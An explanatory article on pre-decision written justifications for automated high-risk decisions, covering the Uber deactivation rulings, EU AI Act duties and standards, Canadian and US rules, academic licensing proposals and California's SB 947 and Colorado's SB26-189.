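# Written justification before automated high-risk decisions take effect

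## What a pre-decision justification is

A pre-decision justification is a set of reasons, recorded before an automated system goes into use or before one of its decisions takes effect, that other people can inspect later. Some laws and technical standards require one, and some organisations impose the requirement on themselves. The practice is older than computing. In many countries, police officers have to explain in writing why they want to search a house before a judge authorises the search. With automated systems, software proposes the outcome and a person approves it, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether that person thought about the decision.

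### From fraud flag to closed account

Four Uber drivers brought a case of this kind to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled in April 2023. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud. This amounts to dismissal, because a driver cannot get fares without an account.

*Uber judgment*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, sets out how Uber told the court it closed drivers' accounts for fraud. Software called ERAF looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Before anyone switches on such software, a regulator or the company's management could demand a justification for the whole system, including why it uses these rules and how many honest drivers they will flag. When the software flagged a driver, it could also supply a machine-written rationale, meaning a text that an automated system produces to support its own recommendation. The flag went to two members of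 Uber's operational risk team, whose protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output before confirming fraud. They were the reviewers, the people who must accept, change or reject a recommendation before it takes effect. An employer could require reviewers to write down why the driver's conduct was fraud and what else they had checked, and software can block the account closure until they do. Uber then closed the account and sent the driver a message, which in three of the four cases gave no details of the breach. Uber treated all four decisions as final.

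Uber did not explain to the court how the two reviewers had influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or heard their side. They held that software alone had in effect made those three decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids such decisions when the consequences for a person are serious. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible enough. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied and ordered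 €584,000 in penalty payments.

Uber's obvious evidence would have been reasons in the reviewers' own words, dated before each closure. Even those might not have satisfied the court, since staff can fill in a form as mechanically as they click a button.

In a later, separate case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for deactivating drivers without any human intervention, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the case. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that from 2018 to 2022, drivers were temporarily suspended for suspected fraud and permanently removed for persistently low ratings. Uber has appealed. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says the fraud suspensions were usually brief, according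 to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The 2023 judgment poses a harder problem for anyone designing a review step, because in that case Uber had reviewers and written protocols but still could not show what the reviewers had contributed.

### Reasons for the system and reasons for the case

A system-level justification is a documented case, made before a system goes into use, that its use is lawful and acceptably safe. Malgieri (2021), in *“Just” Algorithms*, proposes one version, a statement in which the organisation that controls the data proves in practical terms that its system is not unfair, discriminatory, obscure or unlawful. He would base it on the impact assessment that the GDPR already provides for. Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, go further and propose that the law presume high-risk AI unlawful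 until its developer has justified it. A case-level justification records the reasons for one decision about one person or event before that decision takes effect.

Justifying the system does not replace justifying each decision, or the reverse. Fraud software may perform well across a hundred thousand drivers and still be wrong about the one whose account is about to close. A reviewer who writes careful reasons about each driver can't see from a single case that a rule is flagging hundreds of honest people. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argues that the debate has focused on what to tell the people affected, when the designers of a decision system need explanations just as much. Large organisations split the work between those who set the criteria and those who apply them, and each group depends on the other's reasons.

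### Justification, explanation, log and notice

An explanation describes how an output arose, while a justification is an argument that the decision is acceptable under some rule. Suppose software flags a driver for taking needless detours to inflate fares, one of the suspicions at issue in the 2026 case. The explanation might be that eleven of her trips last week were a third longer than the shortest route. Even if accurate and complete, that explanation would not justify taking away her livelihood. To justify that, somebody would have to add that her agreement with the company treats deliberate detours as fraud, that a reviewer looked for closed roads and found none, and that she had a chance to answer.

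The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the same distinction, according to Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms*. Her example is Eric Loomis, an American defendant whom a risk-scoring tool classed as high-risk. In her view, pointing to his criminal record only describes the reason for the score, and justifying the score also requires the claim that a past record is a suitable indicator of reoffending.

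Sources differ on whether a decision can be justified when nobody can explain the output behind it. In a 2020 ruling, the Hague District Court cited an advisory opinion that the user of a self-learning system does not understand why it finds a link. According to that opinion, a public body that relies on such a system even in part therefore cannot properly substantiate its decisions (reproduced in Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). Strandburg is less strict. Even when the model is opaque, people can explain a good deal about how a tool works, what it is for and how staff use it, and she thinks this information can serve many of the traditional purposes of explanation. But she grants that opacity makes it harder to judge whether a tool's criteria hold up in unusual cases, and a disputed dismissal may well be one. Her position therefore looks sound for justifying a system as a whole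 and weaker for giving reasons about one driver. Models can also be nonintuitive, a problem that Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish from opacity. A reviewer might see exactly which pattern produced the flag and still find nothing in it that she could offer as a reason.

A log records events, such as an employee opening a file at 10:42 and confirming the fraud at 10:43. Such entries can expose a review too short to be real, but an hour of careful review produces the same entries as an hour with the file open in another window.

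A notice reaches the affected person after the decision. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch regulator's draft guidance treats the explanation owed to people as a way for them to check that the processing was lawful and accurate, ask for human intervention and challenge the result. This is useful to a driver, but by then the driver has no income from the platform. Reasons written afterwards are also easier to fit to an outcome that nobody wants to reopen. A justification written in advance records what people thought before acting, which a notice cannot show, and it can also supply the text of the notice.

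### Design choices

Anyone who drafts such a requirement must decide who or what writes the reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) points out that most administrative actions need a rationale when officials take them. This has kept people involved in processes that enthusiasts hoped to automate entirely, but generative AI can now draft the rationale too. Pasquale and Malgieri, in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Experiments in Benefits Administration*, oppose letting it do so for adverse decisions. They argue that due process requires someone to identify the grounds in terms a human can follow, and that predicting the next word of a text is different from understanding the claim. A defender could answer that a reviewer will read and correct the draft, and experiments can test whether reviewers do this.

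The operator can write the reasons instead. The operator is usually the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, may have built a menu of standard reasons into the product. Menus are quick and make records easy to compare, but they limit reviewers to the listed reasons. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* warns that when mandatory software leaves out a legally permissible line of reasoning, a court has no basis for asking why. Free text from the reviewer avoids that problem but takes the most time.

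A second choice is whether to require reasons for every decision or only for an override, when a reviewer departs from the recommendation. Staff at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reportedly worked under the narrower rule. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, they had to justify in writing any disagreement with SweetREX, an AI tool they used to review regulations. Their decisions concerned rules rather than people, but someone reviewing a dismissal would have the same incentive to agree, because only disagreement requires a written explanation. Asking for reasons every time removes that incentive but requires much more writing. An intermediate rule would ask for them only when the outcome hurts someone. The EU's travel authorisation scheme divides human attention in roughly this way. *When Is a Decision Automated?*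 (Palmiotto, 2024) describes how the system issues an authorisation by itself when its checks find nothing and sends any hit to an official.

What a justification should include also depends on who will read it. A driver needs enough detail to contest the facts, while an auditor wants reasons she can compare with the file and with a few hundred others. Reviewers will presumably find out if nobody reads the justifications.

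A justification requirement may or may not block the action when reasons are missing. Uber's protocols were instructions to staff, which a busy employee can skip. Software that won't close the account until a text box is filled in is harder to skip, although any string of characters will fill the box. Blocking is a drawback when waiting is dangerous. A company that suspects real fraud may want to suspend the account first and write the reasons later, but the driver then loses income before anyone has given a reason.

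### Words for risk and for failed review

A decision is "high-risk", in the ordinary sense used here, if a mistake can make someone lose their job, liberty, health or legal status. The term is also a legal category in the EU's AI Act of 2024, one tier below the practices that the Act bans. Systems fall into this category mainly because of their purpose, regardless of how rarely they err. Palmiotto argues that such legal categories miss much of what happens in offices, where software more often assists with decisions than makes them. For example, from 2015 to 2020 the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers scrutinised some groups more than others. The Home Office defended the tool by saying that it only allocated applications and did not decide them.

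Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system failed to flag. The AI Act requires that human overseers be able to stay alert to it, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes. Redoing every case by hand would be one remedy, but it would defeat the purpose of the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the trade-off between relying too much on a system and redoing its work as a main concern of research on automation. The same paper draws on earlier work to list four things an effective overseer needs, none of which a box for written reasons directly provides: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions.

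Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without an examination that could have changed the outcome, whatever the reason. A reviewer may trust the software too much, or may have too many files to examine each one properly. In its July 2025 guidance, the Dutch regulator tries to prevent this by requiring assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

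Measuring how well reviewers catch mistaken recommendations takes two numbers, because a reviewer who overrode every recommendation would have a perfect hit rate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Suppose software recommends 1,000 dismissals, 100 of them mistaken, and reviewers override 60 of the mistaken ones and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Their hit rate, the share of mistaken recommendations they override, is 60%. Their false override rate, the share of correct recommendations they override, is 10%. Even so, 90 of their 150 overrides are errors, because correct recommendations are so much more common.

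*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that giving reviewers a detailed written account of how work had been done reduced missed errors but added many more false alarms. The reviewers were language models, and half the work they checked was flawed, so the rates can't be used to predict how people would perform, but the same calculation applies. When the models also received the account, the share of errors they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, while false alarms on correct work rose from 39% to 60%. Per 1,000 items, that is 7 fewer missed errors and 105 more false alarms, so the account is worth adding only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. Someone might well accept that ratio for wrongful dismissals, but they would have to say so.

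### Three questions and indirect evidence

Does requiring a written justification measurably delay decisions? Does it help reviewers catch a larger share of errors without wrongly overriding many more correct recommendations? And when do reviewers examine a case instead of approving it by habit? To answer these questions well, a study could randomly require some reviewers in a deployed system to write reasons and not others, then reliably determine which recommendations had been wrong.

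Studies like that are scarce, and the Uber litigation suggests one reason. The company argued that information about its anti-fraud processes was a trade secret, and outsiders can hardly run a trial on a system without knowing how it works. Palmiotto similarly argues that the public mostly learns of a government tool only after it has infringed someone's rights. Nobody can calculate how often decisions are correct without knowing the truth, and whether a driver meant to defraud anyone may never be settled. Organisations also tend to introduce a new form together with training and a new manager, which makes the form's own effect hard to isolate. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports mixed results for human oversight in general, with inconsistent benefits from aids such as training and confidence scores.

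Other kinds of evidence have to fill the gap. Laboratory experiments come closest to measuring error detection, because the experimenter knows the right answers and can randomly assign people to write reasons or not. But participants seldom have a queue of cases, a boss or a dismissed driver to deal with, and an hour-long session is too short for habits to form.

Some hospitals and clinics require doctors to type a reason before an order goes through. Trials of this requirement can follow doctors treating real patients over months, showing whether their behaviour changes and whether the effect lasts. But these trials usually count prescriptions of a type that doctors are discouraged from writing, and a fall in those only indirectly measures errors caught. Doctors are also justifying actions they proposed themselves, whereas the reviewer of an algorithm judges a proposal they did not make.

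Judicial warrants are closer in structure to the dismissal case. One party gives written reasons, and a second must approve before anything happens. Court records show how long approval takes and how often judges refuse, but they don't show on their own whether judges review applications carefully. Careful judges who receive good applications and careless judges who sign whatever arrives would both approve nearly everything. Records from benefits offices and insurers have the same weakness, except where appeals later reveal which decisions were wrong, and people who appeal are not a random sample.

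Auditors who don't know the correct decisions in real cases can plant known errors among those cases to see whether reviewers notice. This tests reviewers during their normal work, but only on errors the auditors thought to plant, which may be easier to spot than those the system actually makes.

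## Written justification before a system is put into use

The EU's AI Act requires companies to justify a high-risk system in writing before they sell it. For example, a company might sell recruitment software that reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting everyone below a threshold. A logistics firm might buy it to hire warehouse managers, and a city council might buy it to hire care workers. The Act calls the software company the "provider" and its two customers "deployers".

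Their duties have not started yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the AI Act, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow national preparations.

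A provider that sells the first copy of a system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that system without a justification until it significantly changes the design. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, such as councils, but a version intended for private employers may never need a justification.

### Claiming an exemption

Annex III covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies, and scoring applicants is profiling, so the provider can't claim the exemption for its main product.

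Suppose the company also sells a cheaper version that only converts CVs into a common format. It could call this a narrow procedural task. Under Article 6(4), it must then write down its assessment before the product goes on sale and give it to a national authority on request. Nobody outside the company has to read or approve the assessment.

The provider must also enter the exempt product in a public EU database. The original rules, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, required the provider to name the condition it relied on and summarise its grounds. The 2026 amendments removed the summary requirement. According to the recitals, this makes registration simpler and more proportionate, and the provider must still document the full assessment. But a job applicant who looks up the product will now learn only which condition the provider relies on, not why the provider thinks it applies. Officials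 deciding which assessments to request have also lost an easy way to spot weak ones.

Official guidance could reduce disagreement over classification. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the European Commission had released draft guidelines on classification, which also cover the role of human oversight.

### The provider's file

Providers can use European standards to show that they have met the remaining requirements. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, authorities must presume that a provider following the standard complies with the requirements it covers. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the provider does not comply.

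Work on the file starts with risk management. The provider identifies what could go wrong for applicants when employers use the software as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. It might find that scores fall for people who took parental leave, or that busy recruiters reject everyone below the threshold without opening a CV. It then chooses remedies, tests the software against measures it set beforehand and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider makes that decision alone, and it is the part of the file most like a justification because it is a judgement about whether people should use the system at all. The standards body CEN published a draft standard for this work, *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment in May. It is not yet a European standard, so following it brings no presumption of conformity.

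The provider next compiles the technical documentation, which must be ready before the product goes on sale. It describes the training data, the tests, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. For the scoring software, it should explain why the developers thought past hiring decisions were a sound basis for predicting who would be a good employee. Under the amended Article 11, the documentation must show that the system complies and give national authorities and notified bodies (independent assessors that governments designate) the information they need to check this. Employers receive instructions for use instead, and applicants receive neither document. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to create.

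The software must also record events automatically while it runs. The provider designs the logs, and the provider and the employer must each normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A rejected applicant may take longer than that to discover a pattern of discrimination. CEN's draft logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), would require logs to be kept longer for some irreversible harms, until someone can identify and attribute the harm. CEN released the draft for formal comment in May 2026 and plans to publish the final standard in May 2027, about six months before the recruitment rules start. The Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal.

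The provider must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build in safeguards, such as a screen that shows the CV before the score, or specify what the employer should do. The provider's documentation must assess which oversight measures are needed. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, the Act does not expressly require an experiment showing that recruiters who use the screen catch wrong scores, and it does not require recruiters to write down reasons before rejecting someone. It does require two people to verify some biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, but that rule does not apply to recruitment.

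A draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is at an earlier stage than the logging draft. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with public comments due by 7 October 2026. It too has not been cited in the Official Journal. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as mainly for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service. Even a good final version may therefore help the software company more than the council's hiring manager.

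The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures that settle, for example, who may approve a design change and what staff do after a serious incident. The standard for this is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, following a Commission decision in the Official Journal. Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, will probably have more to do, because the Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions out of line with the Act.

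EN 18286 is a standard for organisations. The October 2025 draft of CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) treats quality as compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers. The draft also has an annex on consulting people whose fundamental rights are at stake, but the annex is informative, so companies can ignore it and still conform to the standard. A company could have excellent procedures for approving design changes and still approve a model that underrates women.

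### Who checks the file

No one outside the provider has to approve recruitment software before it goes on sale. Article 43 prescribes conformity assessment by internal control, in which the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its own documentation with the legal requirements and confirms that it developed the product as described. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

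Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently involve a notified body, as the European Union confirms in the recitals to the 2026 amendments. For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the existing product law. Some of those laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. These manufacturers may also assess the AI themselves, but only if they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements. The risk, logging and oversight standards are still in draft, so manufacturers can't yet meet that condition through standards alone.

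The provider's last task before selling the scoring software is to register it in the EU database. The entry includes the software's intended purpose, a short description of how it works and the declaration of conformity. The public can read the entry but not the risk analysis or technical documentation. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act nationally, can demand those documents later. An equality body that suspects discrimination can also obtain documents it needs, but under the amended Article 77 it has to request them through the market surveillance authority.

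Providers risk fines if they write a careless file. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving misleading information. The deterrent depends on someone asking for the file, and authorities will have to choose which of many products to check.

### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

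So far only the provider has written anything, and it may know little about care work or the local labour market. Article 27 requires some deployers to add a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a system. The council must do this because it is a public body, but the logistics firm does not have to, because the duty covers private organisations only if they provide public services or are certain kinds of lender or insurer.

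The council describes how it will use the software, how often and for how long. It identifies which groups of people the software is likely to affect and how it might harm them. It sets out how staff will oversee the software and what the council will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. For care worker jobs, it might note that many applicants trained abroad and that the software could misread their certificates. The software's provider could hardly have foreseen such problems for every customer.

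The council must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but it does not need the authority's approval to start. The amended law lets the council reuse relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing, so it doesn't have to write the same thing twice. The EU's AI Office must develop a questionnaire template, including through an automated tool. A standard questionnaire also makes it easier to finish an assessment without thinking about care workers.

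The logistics firm will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment too. It does not have to publish the assessment, and it must consult the data protection authority beforehand only if a high risk remains after its safeguards. Software that wrongly scores a warehouse manager therefore gets less written scrutiny than software that gives a care worker the same score, even though both people lose a job.

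### Canada and the United States

Canada and the US require similar assessments for their own governments' use of AI, but not for private employers. Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using a system. The assessment is a questionnaire whose answers determine the system's impact level, from I to IV. The US rules for "high-impact" AI come from an April 2025 memorandum by the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

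| | EU, recruitment software | Canada, federal departments | US, federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A use listed in Annex III, unless the provider claims an exemption | An automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision | AI output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety |
| Author | The provider, plus the deployer if it is a public body | The department that will use the system | The agency that will use the system |
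| Approver | Nobody outside the company | In the 2023 version, the department's deputy head at level III and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, at level IV | An agency official who accepts the risk, after an internal review by someone not involved in development |
| Publication | A database entry, without the file | The results of the assessment, before launch | A public inventory of AI uses, without the full assessments |
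| Waiver | An authority may temporarily allow use before assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security | No counterpart to the US waiver | The agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement in writing |

Of the three, Canada gives outsiders the most information for scrutinizing a department's assessment. A journalist or union can read the results and ask why a department scored itself at level II. This check is necessary because a department that answers optimistically gets a lower level and avoids the need for higher approval.

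In the US, whether the requirement applies depends largely on the words "principal basis". An agency that screens job applicants by score could say that its recruiters make the decision and the score merely informs them. To waive a requirement, the chief AI officer has to find in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary.

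### Green's demand for evidence

Green (2022) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that Canada also relies on people to make the final decision when a system is high-risk. Green examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. He concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably provide the oversight such policies call for.

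He thinks the policies also make matters worse. An agency can adopt a flawed tool and reassure the public that a person checks every result. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who failed to notice.

Green would still allow government algorithms and human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in a particular high-stakes decision. The agency should reject an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is poorly suited to the decision, even if people would check its results. The agency must also present empirical evidence that its planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It must then publish the justification, which the public must review and approve before the agency may use the algorithm.

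Under Article 27 the council can write that two trained recruiters will review each recommended rejection, but Green's proposal would require it to show that recruiters in that position notice when the software is wrong. The council could plant wrong scores among several hundred old applications and measure how often its recruiters catch them and how often they override correct scores. Such a test costs money and is too short to capture habits, but the council would learn more from it than from a description of the recruiters' training.

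Requiring public approval for every system is harder to defend. Residents may have strong views about an algorithm used to investigate families for neglect and none about one that sorts applications for parking permits. Green limits his proposal to high-stakes decisions, which helps, but someone must still decide which decisions those are. An agency that prefers to avoid a public vote or hearing has a reason to count few decisions as high-stakes.

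### Presuming a system unlawful

In earlier work, Malgieri and Pasquale argued for a legal presumption against unjustified high-risk AI, which would apply to private companies as well. Their *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023) turns this presumption into a licensing scheme. A provider would have to show that its system meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. A public authority would evaluate this justification before the provider could sell the system, and the public could see at least a summary of it.

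The argument for requiring written justification beforehand starts from the weaknesses of punishment after the fact. Outsiders can rarely see inside AI systems, so the abuses they find are probably a small part of the total. Developers often have far more money than the authorities supervising them and can treat a small fine as a business expense. Lawsuits may take years, and money can't repair some of the harm.

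Late enforcement can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Malgieri and Pasquale give the example of Replika, an AI companion app. When Italy's data protection authority took action against it in 2023, some users who had come to depend on the app were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but by then either allowing the app or stopping it could harm people. If the company had needed a licence first, fewer people would have become attached to an unlawful product.

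The example is less persuasive for recruitment software, since applicants don't grow fond of the system that scores them, but employers do come to depend on it. After two years with the software, the council may have too few recruiters left to read every application, and a ban would be much more disruptive than a refusal at the start.

The AI Act already requires work in advance, so the disagreement is partly about who must be convinced. Under the Act, the recruitment provider assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. If it has followed a harmonised standard, an authority that doubts its compliance with the requirements covered by that standard has to prove otherwise. Under a licence, doubt would count against the provider. Malgieri and Pasquale also criticised the draft Act for having a fixed list of high-risk uses, no general principle of fairness and no duty to publish the justification.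 The final Act does not give the public access to the file itself.

### Cost, administration and self-assessment

Critics of these schemes can point to their cost. A provider must do much the same paperwork whether its software screens a thousand applicants or a million, so a start-up pays far more per applicant than a large competitor. EU legislators have accepted much of this objection. The 2026 amendments extend simplified documentation to more companies and let all small and medium-sized providers set up quality management in a simplified way. Malgieri and Pasquale reply that governments find jobs and growth easier to count than discrimination, and so give too much weight to the cost of compliance. That may be true, but a regulator can't use it to work out how much documentation is worth the cost.

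Administration is a bigger problem for licensing. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties because standards and national assessment arrangements were not ready, even though most Annex III providers will assess themselves. A licensing authority would have had to read every application. Employers could go on using recruitment software without a file during the delay. If the law had presumed such software unlawful, the same delay would have kept it off the market, including any products that treat applicants more fairly than human recruiters do.

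Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with the most troubling practices of the largest companies and using licence fees to fund regulators. For example, they would ask providers to demonstrate fairness, accuracy and validity once a system has affected more than one million people. This would make the workload manageable, but a provider that only has to show this after a million people have been affected is not really justifying its system in advance. Many recruitment tools would never reach the threshold, although an unfair rejection does the same damage when the software has few customers.

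Self-assessment avoids the queue for outside review but leaves a company to judge a product it has already paid to develop. Defenders can answer that the company knows the software best, signs a declaration that can later be used against it, and faces fines if it misleads the authorities. A written file also stops the company from inventing a new explanation after a scandal. These are good reasons to require the file, but they don't show that companies will judge their own residual risks strictly.

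Outside approval would also have limits, because an assessor who only reads the file sees only the tests that the provider chose to run. To find out whether the software underrates people who trained abroad, the assessor needs access to the software and suitable applications to test it with. The Canadian approach costs less and lets critics examine the assessment, but they too depend on what the department disclosed. For the recruitment software, the most useful modest change to the EU design would be to publish the provider's reasoning on residual risk and the council's impact assessment, with trade secrets removed. Applicants' lawyers and equality bodies could then decide which claims to challenge, without every product having to wait for a licence.

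### One rejected applicant

Suppose the provider's tests show that the software wrongly recommends rejecting 5% of qualified applicants, and the provider has good reasons to accept this error rate. The council receives 2,000 applications, 800 of them from qualified people. If the test result holds for this group, the software will recommend rejecting about 40 qualified people, and nothing in the provider's file will identify them.

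One of the 40 is a care worker with eight years' experience whose foreign certificate the software failed to recognise. The logs may show her score and the version of the software that produced it. CEN, in its draft logging standard, defines traceability under the AI Act as the ability to reconstruct how the system functioned, so that an authority or provider can verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The software could pass that check and still reject her, because some wrong recommendations are part of its normal operation at a 5% error rate.

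The provider also wrote its file before the council chose a threshold. With a threshold of 40 points, the software might pass her over in one of a hundred similar cases, and with a threshold of 70, in most of them. In its impact assessment, the council may list foreign certificates as a risk and promise that a recruiter will check them, but the assessment can't show that anyone opened hers.

Eduverse notes that the Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority and obtain explanations of individual decisions that rely on Annex III systems. If she asked for an explanation of her rejection, the council would have to describe the software's role and the main elements of the decision. If the recruiter had written nothing down before rejecting her, the council would have to work out its reasons from a score, a timestamp and the recruiter's memory.

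## Written justification before an individual decision takes effect

The recruiter did not breach the AI Act by rejecting the care worker without first writing down reasons. Most laws on individual decisions require a person to take part, and some make the organisation prove afterwards that the person did, but few require that person to record reasons before acting. California's new workplace law comes closer than most to requiring this.

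### California's SB 947

California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), said the bill would be the first such law in the United States. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers decisions to discipline or dismiss an employee. Its review duty does not cover hiring, so the law would not have helped the care worker.

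The Act forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. An employer that relies on the output less than that does not have to provide the corroboration or the accompanying notice.

Much therefore depends on the word "primarily", which the Act does not define. Suppose a warehouse dismisses a packer after software reports that her scanner was idle for 47 minutes, and her manager adds that she was late twice that month. If she would have kept her job without the software's report, one could say the warehouse relied primarily on it. The warehouse's lawyer could answer that the manager weighed three incidents and the software supplied only one. Both are ordinary uses of the word, so the Labor Commissioner or a court will have to choose between them.

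The second reading favors employers, but they bear the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must demonstrate that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. The Act does not require the reviewer to write anything down, but a prudent employer has good reason to ask for a dated note, because either defense is hard to prove from memory.

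The clause has a drafting flaw. It first refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the Act refers to discipline and termination. The legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed "deactivation", the word platforms use for closing a worker's account, as the bill narrowed, but they seem to have missed this instance. Some employer will probably argue from this wording that the burden of proof does not shift in an ordinary dismissal, though the argument may well fail because the clause mentions termination later in the same sentence.

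#### What the reviewer has to do

The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the data behind the output or with other relevant information. The Act's examples of other information include personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses, but it doesn't require any of them.

The first option is weak. In the packer's case, the reviewer could open the scanner's records, find 47 minutes without a scan and confirm the decision. The records would be accurate, but they would not show that a supervisor had sent her to help clean up a spill.

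An earlier version of the bill required more. A California Legislature analysis of the June 2026 text describes a duty to "conduct an independent investigation and compile corroborating or supporting information". An investigator who spoke to the supervisor would have learned about the spill, and compiling the information would have created a file before the dismissal that was close to a case-level justification. The enacted Act requires neither the investigation nor the file. It also gives the reviewer a narrower task, because a reviewer who has to corroborate an accusation can stop at the first fact that fits it.

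If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer may still dismiss the worker on other grounds. The warehouse could disregard the idle scanner and dismiss the packer for lateness if her manager thinks two late arrivals are enough.

#### The notice and the penalties

The employer must give the packer a separate written notice when it informs her of the decision. In the notice, the employer must state that it primarily relied on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact and mention the ban on retaliation. The employer can leave out who the reviewer was, what that person looked at and why it supported dismissal, so it could use the same wording in every notice. The packer may request a description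 of her own data, but the Act gives her no right to the reviewer's reasons.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. A company that skipped the review in 40 dismissals would owe $20,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, which is less than the cost of employing a reviewer for a year. Lawsuits by the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring larger sums, including punitive damages. An earlier version also let workers sue, but CalMatters' digests show that legislators removed that right.

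They also replaced "worker" with "employee" in several places. The Act therefore probably does not cover Uber drivers in California, whom state law generally treats as independent contractors, although its broad definition of employing someone makes this arguable. Unionised workplaces can opt out through a collective agreement that explicitly waives the Act and provides protection from algorithmic management.

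### Colorado's review after the decision

Colorado's SB26-189 covers more decisions than California's law but intervenes at a later stage. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services. The law's duties begin on 1 January 2027. If the care worker had applied for a job in Denver under this law, she would have learned at the outset that the employer was using an automated decision-making tool. If the employer had rejected her, it would have had 30 days to describe the tool's role. She could then have corrected false data about herself and asked for a human review.

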